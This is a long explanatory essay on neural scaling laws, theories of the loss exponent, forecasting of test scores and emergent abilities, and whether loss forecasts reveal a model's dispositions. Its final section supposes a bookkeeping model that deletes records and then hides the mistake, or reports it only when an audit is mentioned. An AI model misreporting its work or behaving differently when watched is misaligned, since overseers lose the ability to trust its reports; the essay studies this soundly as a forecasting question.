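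"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also reports a direct search for the skills. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, computed the gradient for each one, and grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that these tokens rely on the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, including one in which the model continued numbered sequences. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08, based on the exponent of 0.083 that the team measured for Pythia's loss. The measured slope was −1.24, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so it considered the result compatible with the theory.

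That agreement is weaker than it sounds. In this theory the loss exponent is the absolute value of the slope minus 1, so a slope of −1.24 implies an exponent of 0.24, almost three times the measured 0.083. With an uncertainty of 0.2, the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes Kaplan's exponent and both versions of Chinchilla's.

### More features than dimensions

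Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look for the cause in the network's width instead. A network of width m represents each token as a vector of m numbers. Directions in this m-dimensional space represent features, which are properties of the text such as "this is French" or "this sentence is a question". Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, and the presence of one feature then weakly activates the direction of another. Researchers call this superposition.

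Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/m on average, which is about 0.0039 at width 256 and about 0.00024 at width 4,096. If the errors come from overlaps, the excess loss should fall as one over the width.

Liu and colleagues found two regimes in a small artificial model. When superposition is weak, the model represents only the most common features, without interference, and ignores the others. The loss then depends on how frequent the ignored features are, much as in the quantization model. When superposition is strong, the model represents every feature with some overlap, and the loss is inversely proportional to the model's width across a wide range of feature frequencies. They also examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all four. They report that the losses matched the prediction.

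If this is right, the exponent depends mostly on geometry and very little on the text. Training on text with a different distribution of skills could distinguish this explanation from the quantization model. The exponent should change if the quantization model is correct and stay almost the same if the strong superposition explanation is.

### Predicting the exponent in advance

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to calculate a scaling exponent from text. It starts from how far back a model can usefully look when it predicts the next token. Tokens are less strongly related the farther apart they are. The team measured this in a collection of text by comparing how often pairs of tokens occur n places apart with how often they would by chance. The strength of the relation fell roughly as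 1/n^β.

A model can only learn from a relation that stands out from chance. In a sample of P tokens the random variation in such counts is about 1/√P, so the farthest useful distance is the one where 1/n^β equals 1/√P. Solving for n gives

n = P^(1/(2β))

Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token less uncertain. The team found that the uncertainty falls towards its floor as 1/n^γ. Putting the two together gives the excess loss as a function of the amount of text:

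L − floor ∝ 1/P^(γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by OpenAI's models, the team measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much training text, a model can use context 3.7 times as long, and its excess loss falls by about 35 percent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The team then trained models on increasing amounts of each text, and the measured exponents overlapped with the predicted ranges at almost every point.

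This is the best case so far of deriving an exponent instead of fitting it, but the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained language models, because nobody can count how often every possible run of 20 tokens occurs. The estimates agreed across several architectures, which suggests that γ describes the text, but a developer would still have to train models before making the prediction. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns nearly everything within the distance it can use. The team found this true for short distances in its own models and expects it to fail for shallow networks. The farthest useful distance in the experiments was a few tens of tokens, while large commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

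Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for nearly the opposite view. They claim that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that the text and the architecture change only the constants in front:

L = L₀ + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/D^(1/3)

Here L₀ is the floor, m the width, ℓ the number of layers and D the amount of text. The 1/m term is the superposition result. The 1/ℓ term arises because the layers do similar jobs and their errors average out. The cube root of D comes from the way models turn scores into probabilities. When a model is nearly sure of the next token, the gradient becomes very small, and each step of training helps less. If developers choose the best ratio of width to depth, the 1/m and 1/ℓ terms combine into one proportional to one over the cube root of the number of parameters. The best split of compute then increases model size and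 text by the same factor, as Chinchilla's designers recommended. With 64 times the compute, a developer would use 8 times the parameters and 8 times the text, and the loss above L₀ would halve.

The formula fits Pythia, the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and a third family of models, called Farseer. The evidence is strongest for training time, where exponents fitted freely to four Pythia models lay between 0.31 and 0.37. For width and depth, the Pythia fit estimates three constants from only six models, and Liu and Gore themselves consider it less conclusive. They also excluded Chinchilla runs trained on little text because, they argue, the formula describes only well-trained models. The reconstructed Chinchilla runs determine the constants of a scaling law only loosely, so a good fit with the exponents fixed at one third shows only that those values are consistent with the data. Liu and Gore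 present their view as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

Physicists call this kind of insensitivity to detail "universality". *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) derives a form of it with a mathematical technique from physics, but only for weakly non-linear networks trained on data that already follow a power law.

In their 2026 papers, Cagnetta and colleagues predict that ten times as much text should cut the excess loss by 28 to 35 percent, while Liu and Gore predict 54 percent. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right at different stages of training. The text would set the exponent early on, while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the cube root would apply once the predictions become sharp. If so, the loss curve should get steeper at some point, which researchers could look for.

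The dispute matters to developers who are running out of new text. If the cube root comes from the number of training steps, as Liu and Gore believe, repeating good, varied text should keep lowering the loss. On Cagnetta's account, repeating the same tokens cannot reveal a relation too faint to detect in them.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues, including Michaud, make the broadest case for optimism in a 2026 paper, arguing that the pieces of a full theory are already appearing. They call the theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that calculate how things move. They want it to cover the training process and the network's internal representations, final weights and performance. They offer five lines of evidence.

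Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. If a network has no non-linear steps between its matrices and training starts from a suitable point, a formula describes the whole course of learning. The network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks often learn in a similar order.

Another theory is that networks become simpler in the limit of infinite size, as gases do. The derivation of muP uses this limit, and Simon's group counts muP's success as separate evidence that theory can disentangle the effects of hyperparameters.

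They also point to simple empirical laws, of which the scaling laws are the most famous. A less famous one describes how sharply the loss curves upward around the current parameters. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and each step lands farther away. Steps stop getting closer once the curvature reaches 2/η, here 200. When researchers train ordinary networks on the full data set at every step, the curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Theorists can explain much of why it stays there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

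Their last piece of evidence is that networks with different architectures and training data often reach similar performance and develop similar representations, which would be odd if these similarities had no common cause.

Simon and colleagues compare the scaling laws with those of Kepler and Boyle, which people found by measurement long before anyone could derive them. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. Newton later derived this from gravity and showed that it is not quite exact, because the planet's own mass has a small effect. The loss laws are reliable enough that it is fair to expect them to have a cause, but these examples leave out regularities that were never explained. In the eighteenth century, astronomers had a simple formula for the planets' distances from the sun. It predicted the distance of Uranus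 to within about 2 percent before William Herschel discovered the planet, but was wrong by almost 30 percent for Neptune. Most astronomers now doubt that the formula reflects any physical law.

Simon's group writes that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They add that no framework can robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they credit Cagnetta's team with a step in that direction. They also observe that the exponents do not look like simple fractions, which is at odds with Liu and Gore's exponent of one third. They reply to critics who say that decades of theory have produced little that large models are new, experiments on them are cheap, and partial theories such as muP are already useful.

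### What a finished theory would add

A theory that determined the exponents would make forecasts of loss more reliable, because developers would have fewer constants to fit from small runs. It would also predict where a scaling law should become inaccurate, as molecular theory does for the ideal gas law in cold and dense gases. Developers could also use it to predict the effects of a new mixture of text or a new architecture, which now requires another series of small runs.

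A theory of the scaling laws would probably explain much less about what the model does. Simon and colleagues distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning. Learning mechanics is the physics, and they place it farthest from the psychology, which includes a model's capabilities, personality and goals. The biology, in between, is mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and procedures inside a trained network. Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics will help interpretability by defining terms like "feature" exactly and explaining how such structures form during training, but they accept that it is too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

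Cagnetta's theory predicts the loss curve from β and γ, which depend on the strength of the relations between tokens and the uncertainty about the next token. Swapping the words "yes" and "no" throughout a collection of text, assuming each is a single token, changes neither of these properties because it only relabels the tokens. β, γ and the predicted loss curve are therefore the same for both collections. Two models trained on them would do equally well, each on its own text, but give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. A theory based on such statistics cannot distinguish the two models, even if it predicts their loss perfectly.

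Of these theories, the quantization model comes closest to explaining abilities, because its basic units are skills. If researchers confirmed it and could list the skills with their frequencies, they could both explain the loss and forecast abilities. Even then, they would know what a model can do, such as continue a numbered sequence or write a convincing threat, but not when it would do it.

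## From loss to abilities: how far task performance can be forecast

Developers and their customers care less about a model's loss than about whether it can write working code or answer a legal question. Researchers measure such abilities with downstream tasks, which are tests such as exam questions, arithmetic and coding problems. If a fixed rule linked the loss to the score on each test, a forecast of the loss would also be a forecast of the model's abilities. Such a rule works quite well for some tests, but nobody has found one for many others. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of this difficulty comes from the models and how much from the tests.

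### Jumps that nobody forecast

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the smooth fall of the loss as models grow with abrupt changes in some test scores. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. The full Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60 percent.

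The Anthropic team compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. They also pointed out that some abilities stay unknown until someone happens to type an input that calls for them. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic. Performance on such abilities can't be forecast before someone thinks to test for them.

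Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the jumps their usual name. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), they call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they conclude that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed the scale at which each of several dozen abilities first appeared, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
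|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better on mathematical word problems by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Doing better at eight-digit addition by writing out the steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
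| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word-in-Context test had already misled experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and more compute.

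The two results on long addition show that the compute threshold for an ability depends heavily on the method used. Writing out the steps began to help LaMDA with eight-digit sums at about 1/3,500 of the compute that GPT-3 needed to do four- and five-digit sums without writing out the steps. Wei and colleagues make the same point, and they expect better training data to lower the thresholds too.

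### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a test might give credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 increases p¹⁰ from 0.11 to 0.60.

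The same arithmetic makes an ability appear suddenly even though the loss falls smoothly. In the next table, the loss on the answer's tokens halves each time the model becomes eight times larger. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token, so the chance of getting ten tokens right is e^(−10 × loss).

| Relative model size | Loss per answer token (nats) | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
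|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 entirely right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, and a researcher would conclude that it could not do the task. The column of wrong tokens shows steady progress over the same range of models.

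Schaeffer's team tested the argument on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept exact match but used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors, they found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported appeared under two ways of scoring, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model can therefore go from zero to full marks when the probability it gives the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

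In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a more cautious claim, that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

The jump still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, but the argument changes what a forecaster should measure. If the answer in Ganguli's example has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 8 and 80 percent correspond to 43 and 93 percent accuracy on a single digit. Even a score of 1 percent corresponds to 22 percent per digit, about twice what guessing would give. On these assumptions, the small models were showing signs of progress that exact-match scoring hid. But the rise from 43 to 93 percent is still steep for a model 13 times as large, and nobody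 had a curve for predicting where it would happen.

### Replies to the metric argument

Wei and colleagues had seen part of this a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among models that still scored near chance. They noted that this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also argued that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests.

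Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. They also used two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. All three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value and then improved. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however the problem is scored. That threshold is real, but large language models have dozens of layers, so it is hard to say how many of the reported jumps have this cause.

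The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases of emergent abilities, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. This is probably the fairest conclusion, but forecasting remains difficult because a smooth curve, though easier to extend than a jump, can still bend. As the newsletter AI Snake Oil notes in a footnote, emergent abilities will be predictable if someone finds a metric that changes smoothly, but finding one is hard, especially for tasks that need a combination of skills.

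### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI found such a metric for one test. Its GPT-4 report describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, which the company registered before training had finished and based only on information from before training began. A model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI took −ln of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a group of problems, and fitted a power law in compute:

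average of −ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

Here C is the training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Like a loss, the left side is zero when every attempt succeeds and grows as the pass rates fall. OpenAI fitted the law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For the third-easiest group, which the report shows in a graph, GPT-4's result fell almost exactly on the forecast line. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

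This result is much better than one would expect from most of the literature, partly because of the conditions of the fit. The fit needs problems that even the small models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. This excludes the problems on which an ability would seem to appear suddenly. The average also hides differences between individual problems, and OpenAI notes that larger models may solve some of them less often. Two problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average −ln(pass rate), about 1.20, as two problems with pass rates of 0.3, but the mean pass rate is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

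The same report describes a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and one of its winning entries was hindsight neglect. A typical question might describe someone who takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10 percent chance of winning 5, and wins. The model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the bet loses 89.50 dollars on average. In the worked examples before the question, good bets always turned out well and bad ones badly, so a model could also have learned to judge by the result. OpenAI's models did worse on this test as they grew, up to and including GPT-3.5. Extending that trend would have given a forecast near zero for GPT-4, but it got almost every question right.

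### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

Many tests ask the model to choose among a few options, and this format also makes scores harder to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to score step by step. They used five families of open models and twelve tests, and for each question they measured how closely the result tracked each model's training compute.

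The first quantity is the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Dividing the probability of the right option by the total for all the options then cut that share to 40 percent. Finally, scoring only whether the right option had the highest probability lowered the share again.

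Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, so the loss on the right answer doesn't determine it. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong ones, it answers correctly, but if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it fails. A model can even start answering incorrectly as its loss on the right answer falls. Suppose it gives the right option 0.04 and the most likely wrong option 0.03, with the rest of its probability on words that are not among the options. If more training raises these to 0.08 and 0.09, the loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 nats, but the model now picks the wrong option.

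Schaeffer and colleagues explain why such accidents need not cancel out over a thousand questions. Moving a little probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so the gains on some questions do not offset the losses on others. The continuous Brier score did not help either, which limits the remedy the 2023 paper recommended. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. For a given probability of the right answer, however, those probabilities varied by orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether such forecasts can work.

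### How often a clean trend exists

Earlier researchers had reported that task scores are a linear function of a suitably transformed loss, such as its exponential. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took the data from one such study, by Gadre and colleagues, and plotted each of its 46 tasks separately. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

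The trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different text, they measure every model's loss on a common text. Gadre's group had trained some models on a web collection called C4 and others on one called RedPajama. When the common text was C4, the RedPajama models reached a given score on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, at a higher loss than the C4 models, so they looked better. When the common text was computer code, the C4 models looked better, though the models were the same.

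A separate study that used some of the same training text included ten of the same tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in the other study, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in Gadre's data but not in the other study, whose models covered a narrower range of losses.

The BoolQ case suggests caution about the figure of 39 percent. Some tasks without a trend might show one if the models covered a wider range, so the figure describes these tasks and these fairly small models and may not generalize. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may help, noting that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train and that training is now routine. For now, developers have to check whether performance on a new test follows the loss.

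### The same recipe with a different seed

Most studies train one model at each size, which hides the variation caused by the seed, a number that fixes a run's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in the seed. For one task, addition, they trained 200 models at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

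At many sizes, scores from different seeds were mostly either high or low, with few in between. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore get a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs changed gradually. For example, that share might rise from 20 to 50 to 80 percent over three sizes, even though each run either succeeds or fails. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jumps are real for individual models but do not always mark the size at which an ability becomes possible. Networks with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, so there is also a minimum size for that ability, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

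They repeated the experiment with real language models. Training a large model 80 times from scratch would cost too much, so they made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, by giving its last attention layer and its output layer new random values. They then continued to train each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10 percent of the mixture was MMLU, some versions scored near zero because they had not learned to reply with one of the options, while the others scored at least 25 percent. The split also appeared in the loss on the answers, so the scoring rule did not cause it. Yet the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 versions had a single smooth peak, with no gap to separate the models that had learned to answer from those that had not.

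In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, which follows sentence structure, and a wrong rule based on word order. With six layers, most seeds produced models that applied the correct rule to every new sentence, but a few produced models that applied the wrong rule every time.

These were small models, or models with some layers reset, and larger ones gave more consistent results on the same task. Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three times the parameters, passed the threshold with every seed. Variation between seeds should therefore matter most for tasks that a given model can only just learn. Very large models will also have such tasks, but their developers will have only one seed, which can't show how much the results vary.

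### Forecasts that have worked

When Meta planned Llama 3 in 2024, it forecast accuracy on ARC Challenge in two steps. Its researchers first trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and fitted a curve from compute to the loss on the right answers. They then fitted a second curve from that loss to accuracy, including the larger models of the previous generation, Llama 2, to cover the higher scores. The combined forecast extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and Meta reports that it only slightly underestimated the largest models. Individual questions on this same test tracked compute poorly, but Meta did not need to know how the wrong options would behave on each question, because the older models had already shown roughly what total score went with a given loss. The second curve would not be available for an ability that no earlier model had.

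Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), used the test scores of about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying numbers accounted for most of the differences between models, much as a few general abilities account for most of the differences between pupils' marks in many subjects. Families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into these numbers. Several abilities that others had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the underlying numbers, and the team could forecast the performance of stronger models from that of weaker ones. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler tests. This can save the cost of an expensive test, but it requires a finished GPT-4, whereas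 OpenAI made its forecast before training.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead of using a formula. It learned from 144 training runs of small open models, each with scores on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, it takes the scores from the first 20 percent of training and the model's individual losses on 256,000 tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though only the formula was given the true future loss. The network also gave ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results, and they contained 77.6 percent.

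The team found that about nine tenths of the improvement came from using a flexible network with access to the earlier scores, and a tenth from the individual token losses. Adding the average loss to the earlier scores did not improve the forecasts. This fits the view that averaging throws away information about abilities, but the result is of limited use for forecasting a model that does not exist yet, because the method needs the first fifth of the training run. The method has also been tried only on multiple-choice tests and, like a network that forecasts the weather, it does not explain its forecasts.

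### From an average towards a single task

Gadre and colleagues, whose data Lourie's team examined task by task, had found clearer trends when they averaged over dozens of tests. Both findings can be true because averaging smooths out jumps on individual tests, just as it smooths the loss in the theory of discrete skills. With 46 tests, a jump from zero to full marks on one of them moves the average by only 2.2 points. Independent random errors also partly cancel, so errors of 5 points on each test would leave the average off by only about 0.7 points.

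Averaging over many tests smooths out sudden jumps in performance only if the tests do not all fail together. MMLU covers 57 subjects, yet its average still jumped in the early reports. One reason may be that every subject uses the same format, so a model that cannot yet reply with one of the options fails at law and physics alike. Averaging over tests that share a format may therefore smooth the curve less than the number of tests suggests.

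How accurately a single test's score can be forecast depends heavily on the test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the network of Hu and colleagues was off by 0.5 points on average, compared with 6.6 for a baseline that guesses the average score of the training runs. On BoolQ, the network was off by 5.3 points and the baseline by 7.0. When predicting which of two training runs would end with the better score on a task, the network was right 76.6 percent of the time.

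Performance on a single question is even harder to forecast, as the ARC Challenge results show, and the result of a single run also depends on the random seed. Near a threshold, the best forecast for one model on one task may be a probability, such as a 60 percent chance that the model will learn the task in a given run. To check such a forecast, a developer would have to train the same large model many times, which is too expensive.

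## From loss to dispositions: what forecasts leave open about wants and conduct

Even a perfect forecast of a model's test scores would leave open how the model uses its abilities. Suppose a company uses a language model to maintain its bookkeeping software, and the model deletes a week of records by mistake. It can report the loss or write that the job went well. Any recent model can write either reply. Which one it writes depends on its dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to act in certain ways.

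### What it would mean for a model to want something

A want can be a pattern of choice that stays the same when circumstances change. If the bookkeeping model reports its mistakes to managers and junior clerks alike, whether or not anyone could find out, and even when reporting means redoing the job, it is reasonable to say it wants people to know about them. If it reports mistakes only when the prompt mentions an audit, it seems more accurate to say it wants to avoid blame.

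Soares uses "caring" in this behavioural sense. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he describes caring about an outcome and being able to steer towards it as two aspects of the same thing. People hope to build AI that could, for example, write down a cure for cancer after years of work. Such a system would have to keep choosing whatever leads to the cure as unexpected obstacles come up, and for Soares that is enough to say that it cares about the cure. Even a chess program cares about winning in this sense.

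The results of any limited set of tests fit many patterns of choice. If a model can either report or hide a mistake in each of twenty circumstances, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns. If developers test ten of the circumstances and the model reports its mistake every time, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns still fit the results. Most people would bet on the simple one in which the model always reports, but that bet depends on an assumption about what kind of pattern training tends to produce.

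A want can also be an internal state that represents an outcome and leads the model to choose actions that bring it about. Researchers could test for such a state by changing it and checking whether the model's choices change to match. If they found it, they could forecast conduct in untested circumstances, much as knowing about molecules lets physicists explain why the gas laws fail for cold, dense gases. Soares wrote in 2023 that researchers had little idea what passes for motivations inside a language model, or what pretraining and post-training do to its internals. Neither sense of "want" implies that the model feels anything.

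You can know what a model will do without predicting its exact words, just as you can know that a friend will return a borrowed book without being able to predict anything they will say. Gyges notes that each word of a model's poem depends on every word of the request, the poem so far, a small random factor, and millions or billions of parameters. The company with the bookkeeping software only needs to know roughly how likely the model is to report a mistake, and how that likelihood changes with the circumstances.

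For seriously harmful acts, the company also needs to know about rare cases. A model that does something harmful in one of every million requests behaves very well on average, but if it answers ten million requests a day, it does harm ten times a day. Simon and colleagues write that the research they group under learning mechanics emphasises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That suits a theory of loss, but someone deciding whether to give a model access to company records needs something closer to a worst-case bound.

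### Two arguments about what a loss forecast shows

People who think that success in forecasting training counts as evidence about conduct seem to rely on an argument like this one:

Premise 1: Developers can predict and control how training goes.

Premise 2: Whoever can predict and control the making of a thing understands the thing.

Premise 3: Whoever understands a thing knows roughly how it will act.

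Conclusion: Developers know roughly how their models will act.

Developers can predict and control the loss in pretraining. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2023), called this kind of precise prediction unusual in the history of software. But he described what developers predict as "coarse-but-useful measures" of capability.

The argument fails because "understands" changes meaning between the premises. If it means forecasting and steering the quantities that developers measure, then controlling the process does bring understanding, but not necessarily of conduct. Dairy breeders could steer milk yield for decades without noticing the effect on fertility. If "understands" means knowing how the thing will act, then controlling how it is made does not guarantee understanding. The forecast also covers only the pretrained model, while customers use a model that post-training has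 changed.

A better version of the argument drops the general principle about making and understanding. Besides the amount of compute, developers choose the text and the rewards, which plausibly shape conduct. That claim depends on experiments on conduct, and the loss forecast adds little support for it.

The opposing argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: A loss forecast predicts one average over a very large amount of text.

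Premise 2: Many models with different dispositions have almost the same average.

Premise 3: A forecast that fits several models equally well cannot show which of them training will produce.

Conclusion: A loss forecast cannot show what dispositions a model will have.

This argument is valid, but it concerns only the forecast and leaves open whether developers can learn about dispositions in some other way. The disputed claim is that many models with different dispositions share the same average loss. This could mean only that such models are possible, which simple arithmetic can show, or that real training runs with the same recipe produce them, which only experiments can establish.

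### One token in a million

When two models predict a single token very differently, their losses averaged over a million tokens hardly differ. How much this matters for conduct depends on how common such tokens are. Suppose some tokens in held-out text begin a person's admission of a mistake. If model A gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5 and model B gives each 0.01, their losses differ by 3.91 nats on each one.

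The table gives the difference in average loss if the models agree on all the other tokens, and compares it with a forecast error of 0.01 nats, which is half a percent of a loss of 2 nats:

| How often a token decides the conduct | Difference in average loss (nats) | Forecast error of 0.01 nats divided by that difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.039 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00039 | 26 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000039 | 2,556 |

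In the last row, the forecast fits both models equally well, although one begins an admission half the time and the other once in a hundred times. Their difference in loss equals the forecast error when the conduct depends on about one token in 390. We can therefore learn something from a loss forecast about conduct that shows up in nearly every paragraph, such as whether the model writes in English, but almost nothing about how the model acts in unusual situations.

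Measuring the losses more precisely would not help much. Suppose a developer compares the two finished models' losses on the same text, and the difference per token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The average over N tokens then has a standard error of 0.5/√N. For a difference of 0.0000039 nats to be twice that error, the developer would need about 65 billion tokens, and would then learn only that the models differ somewhere. A test that takes little compute would show much more, if someone thought to run it. Given a thousand prompts in which it has just made a mistake, model A would begin an admission about 500 times and model B about 10.

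*Dmitry's Koan* considers a version of Meta's Llama with about 80 billion parameters. A simple table of which tokens tend to follow which groups of two or three others accounts for most of the drop in loss between a network with random weights and the trained model. Anyone can build such a table on a personal computer. Its loss is worse than that of OpenAI's first GPT model, and nobody would say that it explains how Llama works. The essay therefore holds that people can interpret a network only at a given level of precision. The same applies to forecasts of loss, since most of the improvement in loss during training comes from things like common phrases, and whatever decides the model's conduct in a rare situation changes the loss only many decimal places further on.

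### Models that score the same and follow different rules

The arithmetic shows only that models with the same loss could behave differently. An older experiment showed that, in practice, the same training recipe can produce models that score alike but behave differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, 100 times on the same task. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

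The models had to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. On held-back examples of the same sort, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The team then gave them sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts, such as answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second's words. This shortcut usually works, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the worst model got none right and the best got 66.2 percent, where guessing would have scored 50.

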